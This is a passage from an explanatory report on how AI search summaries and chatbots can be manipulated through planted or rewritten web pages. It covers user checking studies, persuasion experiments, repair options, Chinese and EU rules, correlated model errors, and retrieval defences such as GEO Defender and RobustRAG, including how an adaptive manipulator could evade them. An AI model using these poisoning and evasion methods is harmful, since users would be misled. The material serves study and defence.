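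According to NPR, Google responded to the finding by pointing out that summaries sometimes draw on several pages and combine the results of several searches. Drawing on several pages doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers compared each claim with all the cited pages together. Combining searches might explain it, but readers can't check a page that the summary used without citing.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical summaries, found that a summary contained 13 claims and cited eight pages on average. A reader would have to open all eight pages to establish that none of them supports a claim. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. A parent who opened one page and didn't find the instruction might reasonably assume that it came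 from another.

Planted pages are a different problem because they do support the claim. An accurate summary of Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking would have passed the Washington University test, so the one-in-nine figure doesn't measure manipulation. A reader who clicks only to compare the wording will be reassured by a planted page. To catch the deception, the reader has to consider who published the page and whether any independent source confirms it.

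Readers who skip the links may be skipping sources less credible than the summary's own. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the summaries' sources averaged 0.73 and all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.62. On the searches where the researchers could compare them, the first link alone scored slightly higher than the summary's sources, 0.78 against 0.74. A summary's accuracy was largely unrelated to the credibility of its sources.

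### The same task with AI and with ordinary search

Click data can't show whether people end up believing something false. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They gave 90 Americans pairs of large cars and asked them to choose the better car in each pair for a delivery business, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5.

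On the first four pairs, the AI users chose correctly about 95% of the time and the searchers about 92%, which is not a significant difference. The AI users took half as long. For the fifth pair, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong. Only 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the searchers.

Of the 51 AI users, 30 asked just one question about the fifth pair. The AI gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The 11 people who asked at least four questions all chose correctly, but the AI had given them no wrong answers to notice. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked for it again. Afterwards, the AI users rated their tool as reliable as the searchers rated theirs. The hypothetical calculation of how many people are misled assumed that half of readers believe a false claim, which looks far too low for a technical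 detail on which people have no prior opinion.

The tool had no access to the web, gave no citations and couldn't hold a conversation. Participants also received a flat fee, so a wrong choice didn't reduce their pay. Someone spending their own money on a car would probably check more. Current engines are much more accurate, but that doesn't make people better at noticing the errors that remain.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted in red any measurement that the model generated with low confidence. On the difficult pair, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, compared with 53% to 58% with it, depending on whether the tool also marked reliable figures in green. Among people who had put the whole problem in their first question, two of 19 asked a useful follow-up without highlighting, compared with 15 of 31 with it. Evidently, people will check when something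 prompts them to. Highlighting might not work against a planted page, however, because a model that copies a false figure from the page may generate it with high confidence.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had a more reassuring result in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two political topics each, such as immigration or climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements before and after the research.

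Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the study's statistical model, this improvement was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The best estimate is therefore that the two worked about equally well, although the interval includes differences of up to half the improvement from doing research. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search users. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey similarly found that people in the United States learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google about crime rates and vaccine safety.

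These results are compatible with the car experiment, because a chatbot can be right most of the time and still mislead nearly everyone when it is wrong. Suppose one car choice in 20 resembled the fifth pair. The AI users would choose correctly 92.9% of the time overall and the searchers 92.3%, so a comparison of averages would show no harm. A manipulator only needs to produce a wrong answer on the one topic that matters to them. The chatbots in the UK study also couldn't search the web, so nobody could have reached their users through a planted page.

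### How far an answer can move opinions

Many questions have no single correct answer, and on these an engine can influence people through what it emphasises. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers moved towards the summary's side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

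Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue and on those who trusted AI. Support for government policies shifted less, and changed significantly only when the summary stressed harms. The shift in attitudes was about seven times as large as the shift caused by the chatbot that secretly slipped opinions into other conversations for eight weeks. This supports the suspicion that an owner would gain more by slanting answers to questions people actually ask. But Xu, Dash and colleagues measured attitudes soon after people read the page, and the effect may have faded later.

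Robert Epstein, an American psychologist, reported larger shifts before chatbots became popular. In his 2015 experiments with Ronald Robertson, biased search rankings typically shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. His 2022 study of the "answer bot effect" tested single answers on 1,736 Americans, using answer boxes above search results and a simulated voice assistant. One biased spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several shifted them by more than 65%. These percentages are relative increases in the number of people who favour a candidate, so a 40% shift would raise a candidate's support from 50 people out of 100 to 70.

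The main criticism is that the Americans in the answer study were choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia. They knew almost nothing about either candidate and had no party loyalty at stake, whereas most real voters have both knowledge and loyalties, and hear from many other sources before they vote. Google also rejected Epstein's later claims that its results had moved millions of votes in the United States. A shift in participants' preferences in a laboratory can't establish those claims, because it doesn't show that the real rankings were biased. The unfamiliar candidates are quite realistic as a test of data voids, though, because people who ask about a subject they have never heard of are in much the same position.

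The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, *Science*). On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *Nature* also published related experiments on elections that December, and heise online reported shifts of up to 10 percentage points in some cases.

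These figures measure the effect of conversations with models that Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed to persuade, not the effect of answer engines. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns, while the median AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation, so the result doesn't show how much more a chatbot changes minds than a page of search results would. The researchers also measured political opinions rather than belief in facts.

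A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a dialogue with the same model. But that message argued for one side, which an ordinary answer about water filters doesn't do. In the UK study of political knowledge, a further trial with 1,711 people found that telling GPT-4o to be persuasive made no detectable difference to what they believed after researching a topic. A short factual answer may therefore affect opinions much less than the *Science* figures suggest. It could still affect a decision much more, as it did for the 23 people who accepted a wrong cargo measurement without anyone trying to persuade them.

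In the *Science* study, the models were most persuasive when they packed in factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A reader who takes a large number of factual claims as a sign of reliability could therefore end up trusting the less accurate answers.

### Asking a second time

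Mike Caulfield advises people to ask an engine to look at the evidence again. He told NPR that this "second whack" usually gets a better response and is "almost always worth doing". In a passage quoted in *sorting prompt*, he recommends doing this "without putting a thumb on the scale". Asking for the evidence for and against a claim gives the engine less of a hint than telling it that the claim sounds false.

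In a demonstration in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield asked Google's AI Mode about the bowling chain Bowlero and the work of the sociologist Robert Putnam. The first reply mostly suited someone planning a night out, and a follow-up about the evidence produced a much more useful answer. The follow-up made the answer more relevant rather than correcting a falsehood.

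Caulfield's observation comes from long experience, not a controlled test. An engine that answers a question correctly three times out of four will often correct a mistake if someone asks the same question again. To find out whether asking for evidence helps more than repeating the question, researchers could collect a set of first answers and, for each one, choose at random whether to ask the question again in a new conversation or ask for the evidence. They would also need to count correct answers that the follow-up made worse.

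The benefit also depends on how many readers ask for the evidence. Suppose 20 out of 100 first answers are wrong, and asking would correct 12 of them but make 2 correct answers wrong. If every reader asked, the number of wrong answers would fall from 20 to 10. If one reader in 20 asked, it would fall only to 19.5 on average.

Nobody outside the companies knows what proportion of readers check what chatbots tell them. The Reuters Institute's survey counted people who ask chatbots follow-up questions about news, but they probably ask most of those questions to get more detail, not to check the chatbot's answers. The closest experimental figure is the two people out of 19 who asked a useful follow-up about the cars, but the sample was tiny and the tool couldn't converse.

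Researchers could get better data. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for laboratory studies that records people's searches, the pages they visit and the AI summaries they see. Agarwal and Sen also redirected a third group of participants to AI Mode and recorded everything they typed there, so someone could count how often those people asked for evidence. The count would probably be unrepresentative, because many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the study's extension, and those who stayed may have liked AI more than most.

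A count of follow-ups would also have to separate true answers from false ones, since checking a correct answer prevents no harm. Researchers could pick answers that later proved false and see whether each reader checked them within a few minutes, for example by asking for evidence, opening a source or searching elsewhere. The providers already have the conversations, but only a browser record would show checks made on other sites.

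## How fast manipulation can be found and repaired

Few readers check an answer, so a false one usually keeps misleading people until the provider corrects it. Centralisation helps here, because the provider can correct its engine's answers without getting every copy of a false page removed from the web. The provider also has better evidence than outsiders, because it can record every question, retrieved page and answer. When Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor to spread 13 posts over five platforms, each platform could see only the posts on its own site. ByteDance, which runs the assistant Doubao, could have seen the same unfamiliar phrase arriving from several sites at once.

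Manipulation can go unrecognised even when the records are available, because nothing in a record marks a page as false, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously", but this catches only the errors that users notice.

Suppose a false claim misleads m people a day. The total is then roughly

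people misled = m × (D + R) + m × (1 − c) × T

where D is the number of days before the provider notices, R is the number of days it takes to make a repair, c is the share of false answers that the repair removes, and T is how many days the claim keeps circulating afterwards. As an invented example, let m be 1,000, D 20 and R 1, so the claim misleads 21,000 people before the repair. If the repair removes 60% of the false answers and the claim circulates for another 60 days, it misleads a further 24,000.

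Making that repair in an hour instead of a day would spare fewer than 1,000 people. Noticing the problem ten days earlier would spare 10,000, and a complete repair would spare 24,000. Central control mainly shortens the repair time, R, which matters least in this example.

### Five kinds of repair

The speeds in this table are rough estimates of how long each repair takes once a provider has decided on it.

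| Repair | Speed | What it can miss | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a website | Hours | Copies elsewhere, new addresses, anything the model learned in training | Users lose whatever was accurate on the site |
| Suppressing the AI summary for a question | Hours | Other wordings of the question | Users get links without an explanation |
| Demoting spam | Days to weeks | Pages that don't look like spam | Honest pages that resemble spam lose readers |
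| Changing how the engine selects sources | Weeks to months | False claims on trusted sites, topics with no good pages | Small and new publishers may lose out |
| Retraining the model | Months | False claims that the engine finds on the web | High cost, and unrelated answers may change |

The right repair depends on whether the model learned the error in training or picked it up while answering, as Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, points out in Beijing Youth Daily's *The Information Game Behind an AI Recommendation* (2026). A provider can get a good indication of which by asking the question again with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, retrieved pages probably caused it and retraining would waste money. If the claim remains, blocking a website won't be enough.

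Blocking a site is quick but easy to get around, since the same falsehoods often appear on other sites, as NewsGuard found with Russian propaganda. Commercial falsehoods spread the same way. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who study competition law at Nankai University, point out in *Clarifying the Boundary Between GEO "Optimisation" and "Poisoning"* (2026) that reposts and cached copies can keep a claim in circulation after a company deletes the original article. They would require the company to contact the other platforms itself.

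Retraining is the slowest repair, but outside fact-checkers can contribute to it by publishing articles that future models train on. According to NPR, Morgan Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false stories once the articles enter its training data.

### What Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek fixed

In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" to the definition of spam in its rules for websites. A site that breaks these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026). Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

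If so, Google already had a rule against pages like Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking, and its systems failed to apply it. A clearer rule doesn't make such pages easier to detect. Software can look for many of the practices the policies list, such as white text on a white background or many near-identical pages, but a single well-written false page shows none of these signs. On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide to the kinds of optimisation it accepts, which may help honest companies follow the rules. Google also finished a general spam update in June. The policies give no figures for manipulated answers, so it is unclear whether the May change has prevented any.

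Microsoft made a narrower repair by turning off Bing's AI summaries for the questions that NPR had reported. This protects people who type those questions, but NPR doesn't report whether other wordings still bring up a false summary. Removing the summary also leaves the misleading pages in the search results. Turning off the summaries was still a sensible stopgap, because pages of links failed less often than AI summaries in NPR's test. Google told NPR that it had also updated some of its responses, but didn't say whether it had changed anything beyond those examples.

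DeepSeek is trying to keep manipulated content out of search results. When it opened its search engine to outside developers on 17 October 2026, it promised to filter out SEO cheating, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. *DeepSeek Opens Its In-House Search Engine To Developers* (Southern, 2026) reports that each result comes with an authority tier for the individual page. Rating pages instead of whole sites could help with platforms where anyone can post, since a good article and a planted one may be on the same site. Any product built on the search engine also inherits the filter's mistakes.

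A commentator writing as Xunkong (2026) cautions in *Not Much Time Left for GEO* that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can catch every manipulation. Xunkong still expects better filters to hurt part of the GEO trade, because some firms make their money from advertising that engines can't yet recognise.

Those firms could respond by placing their clients' material on sites that engines trust. The website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, already sells GEO services. *Xinhua GEO Product Ecosystem Launch* (Wu Shimeng, 2026) reports the company's claim that one car maker reached 98% on both visibility and the share of answers placing it in the top three. At the launch, the head of the China Advertising Association said that material from central state media carries high weight and credibility. A filter that favours such sites might keep out anonymous posts but let in material from companies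 that can afford a state news agency's help.

### A defence that screens rewritten pages

Most filters look for falsehoods, strange wording or hidden commands. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to stop pages that have none of these but that someone has rewritten to suit an engine's preferences without changing the facts. Neither of the two parts of their defence, GEO Defender, requires retraining the model that writes the answer.

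The first part works when the engine narrows ten candidate pages down to five. An existing ranking model scores the pages, and a small addition learns to correct its scores. For training, Li and colleagues used sets of three pages relevant to the same question: an ordinary page, a GEO rewrite of that page, and a second ordinary page. The addition learns to favour both ordinary pages over the rewrite. Its correction for page d is

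r(d) = log [π_new(d) / π_old(d)]

The scores become shares that add up to 1 across the ten pages. Here π_old(d) is the page's share before the correction and π_new(d) is its share afterwards. A positive r moves the page up and a negative one moves it down. For each ordinary page w and rewritten page l, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [r(w) − r(l)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the gap between the two corrections affects the loss. A wider gap gives a smaller loss. Suppose the rewritten page's share falls from 30% to 10% while the original's rises from 20% to 25%. The corrections are then −1.10 and 0.22, a gap of 1.32. A further term penalises any difference between the corrections for the two ordinary pages, so that the addition can't succeed just by promoting one of them.

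The second part is a list of written rules that the answering model receives along with the five pages. The rules help it decide whether to use a page normally, keep it as a fallback or leave it out. Another model wrote them by comparing successful answers with failed ones that either relied on a rewritten page or ignored good pages. Some of the rules therefore protect honest pages that look suspicious.

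Li and colleagues built the defence from 36 examples and tested it on 616 others, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. Across five recent models, the defence cut the average share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2%, and kept it below 8% for every model. The defence also worked against four rewriting methods that were not used in training, although its success varied more on two of them.

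The GPT-5.5 results show what each part contributes. The last column compares the model's total use of ordinary pages with its use of them before anyone planted a rewritten page.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| A general warning about manipulated sources | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Corrected ranking only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
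| Both parts | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The corrected ranking accounted for most of the reduction in failures and only slightly reduced the use of ordinary pages. Adding the rules halved the remaining failures but made GPT-5.5 use less of the good evidence. Across all five models, the use of ordinary pages averaged 94.1%, but two models above 100% raised that average, and the other three were at 87% or 88%. These figures also don't measure the false-alarm rate, because an engine could wrongly drop one honest page and use another more heavily without changing the total.

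False alarms pose a more basic problem, because Li and colleagues describe the rewritten pages as faithful to the originals. One of the seven rewriting methods, taken from Aggarwal and colleagues, adds material such as references and statistics, and honest companies use it too. If a water filter maker adds its real test results to a page, the defence might lower the page's ranking. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ "in intent rather than mechanism", and a ranking model cannot detect intent. A false claim in plain prose, however, might go undetected, especially in a data void.

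The main experiments also didn't include a manipulator who adapts to the defence. Such a person could keep rewriting a page until one version got through, much as CORE adjusts its text to a model's responses. If each version had an independent 6% chance, 20 versions would give a 71% chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.06)²⁰ ≈ 0.71

The real chance would be lower if most versions failed for the same reason. But a manipulator can practise on the defence's published code, or plant several pages at once, whereas the tests used only one. The provider can also update its defence, perhaps with only a few dozen new examples. It would do better to keep its own version secret, although that would also make it harder for outsiders to check.

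Wen and colleagues add that even excellent screening for bad text would leave much commercial influence hidden, because that influence uses accurate material that breaks no rules. A shopper might get true statements about a water filter without learning that its maker had arranged for the engine to find them.

### What outsiders can prove

Outsiders can't see an engine's records, so they have to ask it questions and study the answers. Since answers vary, one example proves little. If an engine includes a false claim in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing the claim at least once in n independent attempts is

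1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An investigator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a claim that appears in 10% of answers, and 299 attempts if it appears in 1%. Checking a repair takes about as many. After 30 clean answers in a row, the claim could still be appearing in nearly 10% of answers, and it takes about 300 clean answers to bring that upper limit down to 1%. A single correct answer is therefore very little evidence that the provider fixed the problem.

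Wen and colleagues propose a regular audit that would put a varied set of questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly. Auditors would record which sites each engine cited, how prominently, and for how long. Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through the companies' paid developer services would cost between $50 and $300, which a newspaper or university could easily afford. However, these services may not behave like the products the public uses, an objection OpenAI raised when Demos tested one of its developer-only models.

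Auditing the public products can break the provider's rules. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries to its search engine without permission, so anyone who wants to sample its AI summaries thousands of times needs the consent of the company under investigation or risks breaking its terms. NewsGuard entered its 30 questions into the chatbots by hand, which avoids this problem but limits the size of the test.

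Even a large sample doesn't show why answers changed. Liu and colleagues could trace their own posts by the made-up details in them. To trace other people's campaigns, Chen and Zhu recommend combining evidence from repeated tests, unusual citation patterns and logs of who published what, where and when. They want GEO firms, platforms and AI providers to keep these logs. They also note that Chinese regulators don't always need to prove an effect, since a made-up ranking can count as false advertising even if no engine has cited it and no shopper has believed it.

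Wen and colleagues want users and regulators to see more of the selection process. Their proposals for users include a short "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows evidence from a separate search. Regulators would require providers to explain in general terms which sources are eligible, how the engine filters them and how it chooses citations. Independent researchers would get controlled access to test the engine and would receive summary data on the eligible sites, but they would not see the company's code.

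Wen and colleagues also want engines to label answers that rest on commercially connected sources. To avoid false alarms, a label would appear only on a clear sign, such as a tracking code that earns the publisher a commission or a tag marking a link as sponsored. They would test the wording on users first, since too many labels could make people distrust good information. Labels would miss a company that secretly plants reviews, because it won't add a sponsorship tag, so the provider would also have to punish hidden promotion, as Wen and colleagues recommend.

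### Standards in China and duties in Europe

China responded to the March 2026 broadcast about the imaginary wristband with a series of industry standards. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary rules for measuring visibility in AI answers, writing vendors' contracts, setting prices and defining manipulation. A commerce federation published one set in June, which classes violations as ordinary, serious or major (Jinri Redian, *Building a New Compliant Ecosystem for AI Marketing*, 2026). A national advertising association launched another in Shanghai on 16 October (Jiemian News, 2026). Both sets have been promoted as the country's first.

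Common measurements and contracts could help an honest buyer avoid a fraudulent vendor. They offer less protection when the buyer wants the fraud. GEO vendors also helped draft both standards. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had survived the broadcast and was now more widely known. Some firms that used to advertise their influence over models' answers were now selling "source management".

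Binding law has more force, but the penalties can be small. ITHome (2026) reported in October that a regulator in Shenzhen fined a GEO provider 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for mass-producing false rankings. At the highest Western price Liu and colleagues found, a single client would pay a provider more than that in three months. Chen and Zhu think existing Chinese law already covers invented rankings and reviews. They think it is harder to deal with campaigns that repeat selected facts until an engine produces a one-sided conclusion, because every statement can be true.

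The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates the providers themselves. Its strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health, undergo yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, and a year later asked both how they were limiting the risks of generative AI, including false answers. A chatbot that searches the web has these duties only if the Commission designates it too.

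The EU's AI Act mainly concerns the model underlying an answer engine. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and providers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But a summary of training data won't reveal a planted page that an engine retrieves when it answers a question, and neither law sets a general deadline for correcting a false answer. The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision. Wen and colleagues suggest adapting these to GEO audits.

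### The power to suppress

Repairs can hurt publishers who have done nothing wrong. Google penalises sites that host outside material mainly to exploit the site's own good ranking, such as a medical site with a page about casinos. News publishers earn money from similar partnerships, and in November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was unfairly demoting these publishers. Google now applies manual penalties under this policy only to results shown outside the European Economic Area. Within it, Google may rank the hosted pages separately from the rest of the site. Affected sites can appeal, and some can take the dispute to mediation.

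If manipulation is rare, even an accurate filter can flag more honest pages than manipulative ones. Suppose that 10,000 of a million pages are manipulative, and a filter catches 94% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest pages. It would flag 9,400 manipulative pages and 19,800 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged pages would be honest. These figures are invented, but a provider would need the real ones to judge whether its filter does more good than harm.

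A publisher that drops in a list of links can at least look up its new position. If an answer engine stops citing it, the publisher may not know whether the cause is a filter, a model update or ordinary variation. Readers know even less than publishers do. Microsoft had a good reason to remove Bing's false summaries, but a reader who sees no summary can't tell whether it was removed for being false or at a government's request.

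## What a variety of engines and sources protects against

Someone who suspects that one engine has suppressed a page or repeated a lie can ask another. That helps only if the second engine doesn't fail on the same question, so the value of having many engines depends on how often they fail together.

Suppose that one engine serves everyone, and that a false claim has a 10% chance of getting into its answers. If it gets in, it reaches every user who asks. Now divide the users equally among ten engines, each with the same 10% chance of repeating the claim. Suppose also that the engines fail independently, so one engine's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The claim still reaches 10% of users on average. The chance that at least one engine repeats it is

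1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and the chance that all ten repeat it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

| | One engine | Ten independent engines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of users who receive the claim | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that some users receive it | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that more than half receive it | 10% | 0.015% |
| Chance that all receive it | 10% | 0.00000001% |

Having ten engines therefore prevents total failure but makes small failures more common. This hardly helps against a false claim about a water filter, because in the long run the same number of people buy the wrong filter. It helps more against a false election result, because a total failure would leave nobody with a correct answer to show the others. Real users are spread less evenly across engines than in this example. ChatGPT receives about half of Americans' prompts, so its failure alone could affect about half of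 the people who ask.

### When engines fail together

Real engines are unlikely to fail independently, because the same planted page or the same gap in the web can affect several of them. A formula from survey statistics converts n related engines into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two engines' failures. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if both engines fail on exactly the same questions. Five engines with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more engines hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 1.7.

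The effective number doesn't give the chance that every engine fails. For two engines that each fail with probability p, that chance is

both fail = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If p is 10%, two independent engines both fail on 1% of questions. With r = 0.6, they both fail on 6.4%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine language models from seven developers. The models read pairs of texts and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.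 The test included no planted pages, so r could be quite different for manipulated answers.

Better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. This 60% is separate from r, which measures whether models fail on the same questions. It matters to users because someone who gets different wrong answers from two engines can at least tell that something is wrong.

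*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. The best single model scored 90.5%.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than equally capable groups. The reduction ranged from 0.18 wrong answers per 100 questions on a test of truthfulness to 4.3 on a very hard exam, where the selected groups also left more questions unanswered. Whether models come from different companies is a poor guide to how much they differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software,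 points out that developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

Users can end up with too little variety even if everyone chooses sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a similar result for hiring. Two firms recruit in turn from the same candidates, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Suppose the best candidates are A, B and C, in that order, but the algorithm ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. If the second firm judges for itself, it may notice that B is better than C. The paper shows that each firm can have good reason to adopt the algorithm even though both would do better, on average, if neither used it.

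Independence can also matter more than accuracy to people who look up facts, even though they don't compete for facts as employers compete for candidates. Suppose two colleagues check each other's work and can use either an engine that is wrong on 10% of questions or one that is wrong on 12%. Each colleague alone would do better with the first engine. But if both use it and get the same answers, neither can catch its mistakes, so both are wrong on 10% of questions. If they use different engines that fail independently, both are wrong on only 1.2%.

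*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the overall welfare loss from monoculture in another model of hiring and concludes that the risk doesn't seem grave. Some people can still lose badly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. The equivalent in search would be an accurate small publisher that no engine cites.

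### What the engines share

Different engines cite very different pages. Grossman and colleagues compared three systems and found the least overlap between Google's AI summaries and Gemini, although Google makes both. Of the pages that either cited for a question, only 11% appeared in both lists, fewer than two pages per question. Google's and Bing's ordinary results also differed greatly, with a similarity of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top results.

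In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared websites instead of individual pages. They asked for 1,000 product rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, and measured the overlap between each engine's sites and those in Google's top ten results. The overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini, 12.6% for Claude and 15.2% for Perplexity. Developers have since replaced several of these models, but the differences are large enough that a page planted for one engine would often not have reached the others.

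When Chen and colleagues asked about niche brands instead of famous ones, most engines' overlap with Google rose by three to four percentage points, and the engines' overlap with one another rose by about one point. These increases are small, but data voids usually occur on niche subjects, where users most need engines to differ.

Engines that cite different pages may still depend on the same search index. Gemini and the AI summaries both search Google's index, so a page that Google removed would disappear from both. DuckDuckGo has long taken most of its ordinary links from Bing. Engines may also answer partly from similar training data. Chen and colleagues found that, when GPT-4o ranked well-known products and brands, 16% of the names on its lists didn't appear in any passage it had retrieved.

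*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of engine protects people in data voids. The researchers found or created 56 voids, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page influenced or appeared in 31% of responses. The rate was 42.3% when the researchers excluded pages on new websites that they hadn't submitted to search engines. Only 26.8% of the answers that used a planted page included a warning about it.

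Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between the three engines, though their experiment couldn't rule out a small one. Similar failure rates don't prove that the engines failed on the same questions. But the website's visibility affected the result, and a page that is easy for one engine to find is probably easy for the others. The failures are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. Phrasing questions sceptically helped only slightly.

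### Combining sources within one answer

A single engine can also benefit from a variety of sources if it checks whether they agree. Without such a check, one bad page may be enough to produce a false answer. Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that was not due to start until later that night. The AI summary named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but the only one that supported this was a satirical Facebook post.

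*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text. In the simplest version, the model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage can't affect the answers based on the others. Software then extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

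RobustRAG reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. For 38% of the questions in one set, it could guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote. Most of the tests involved one false passage among ten.

Suppose an engine retrieves ten passages about which filter removes lead. If seven name a filter that works and three name a planted product, the working filter wins seven to three. If only one names the working filter, three name the planted product and six don't answer the question, the planted product wins three to one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that even people couldn't answer accurately from such passages alone.

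*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaced the keyword count with a search for contradictions. It also answers from each passage separately, then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. Its main guarantee requires that no more than a fifth of the passages are false. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rankings because manipulators can influence them. Because *ReliabilityRAG* uses rankings, it depends partly on how well the search engine keeps out spam.

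RobustRAG also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write many answers for each question. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the passages before the model writes anything. It represents combinations of passages as vectors and chooses the combination closest to the majority. In one test where a fifth of the passages were false, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and 71% of answers were correct.

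This method needs most combinations to contain only true passages, which is harder to achieve than having mostly true passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are false, 28 of the pairs contain only true ones, which is a majority. If three are false, only 21 pairs do, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though seven of the ten passages are true.

### Copies that look like confirmation

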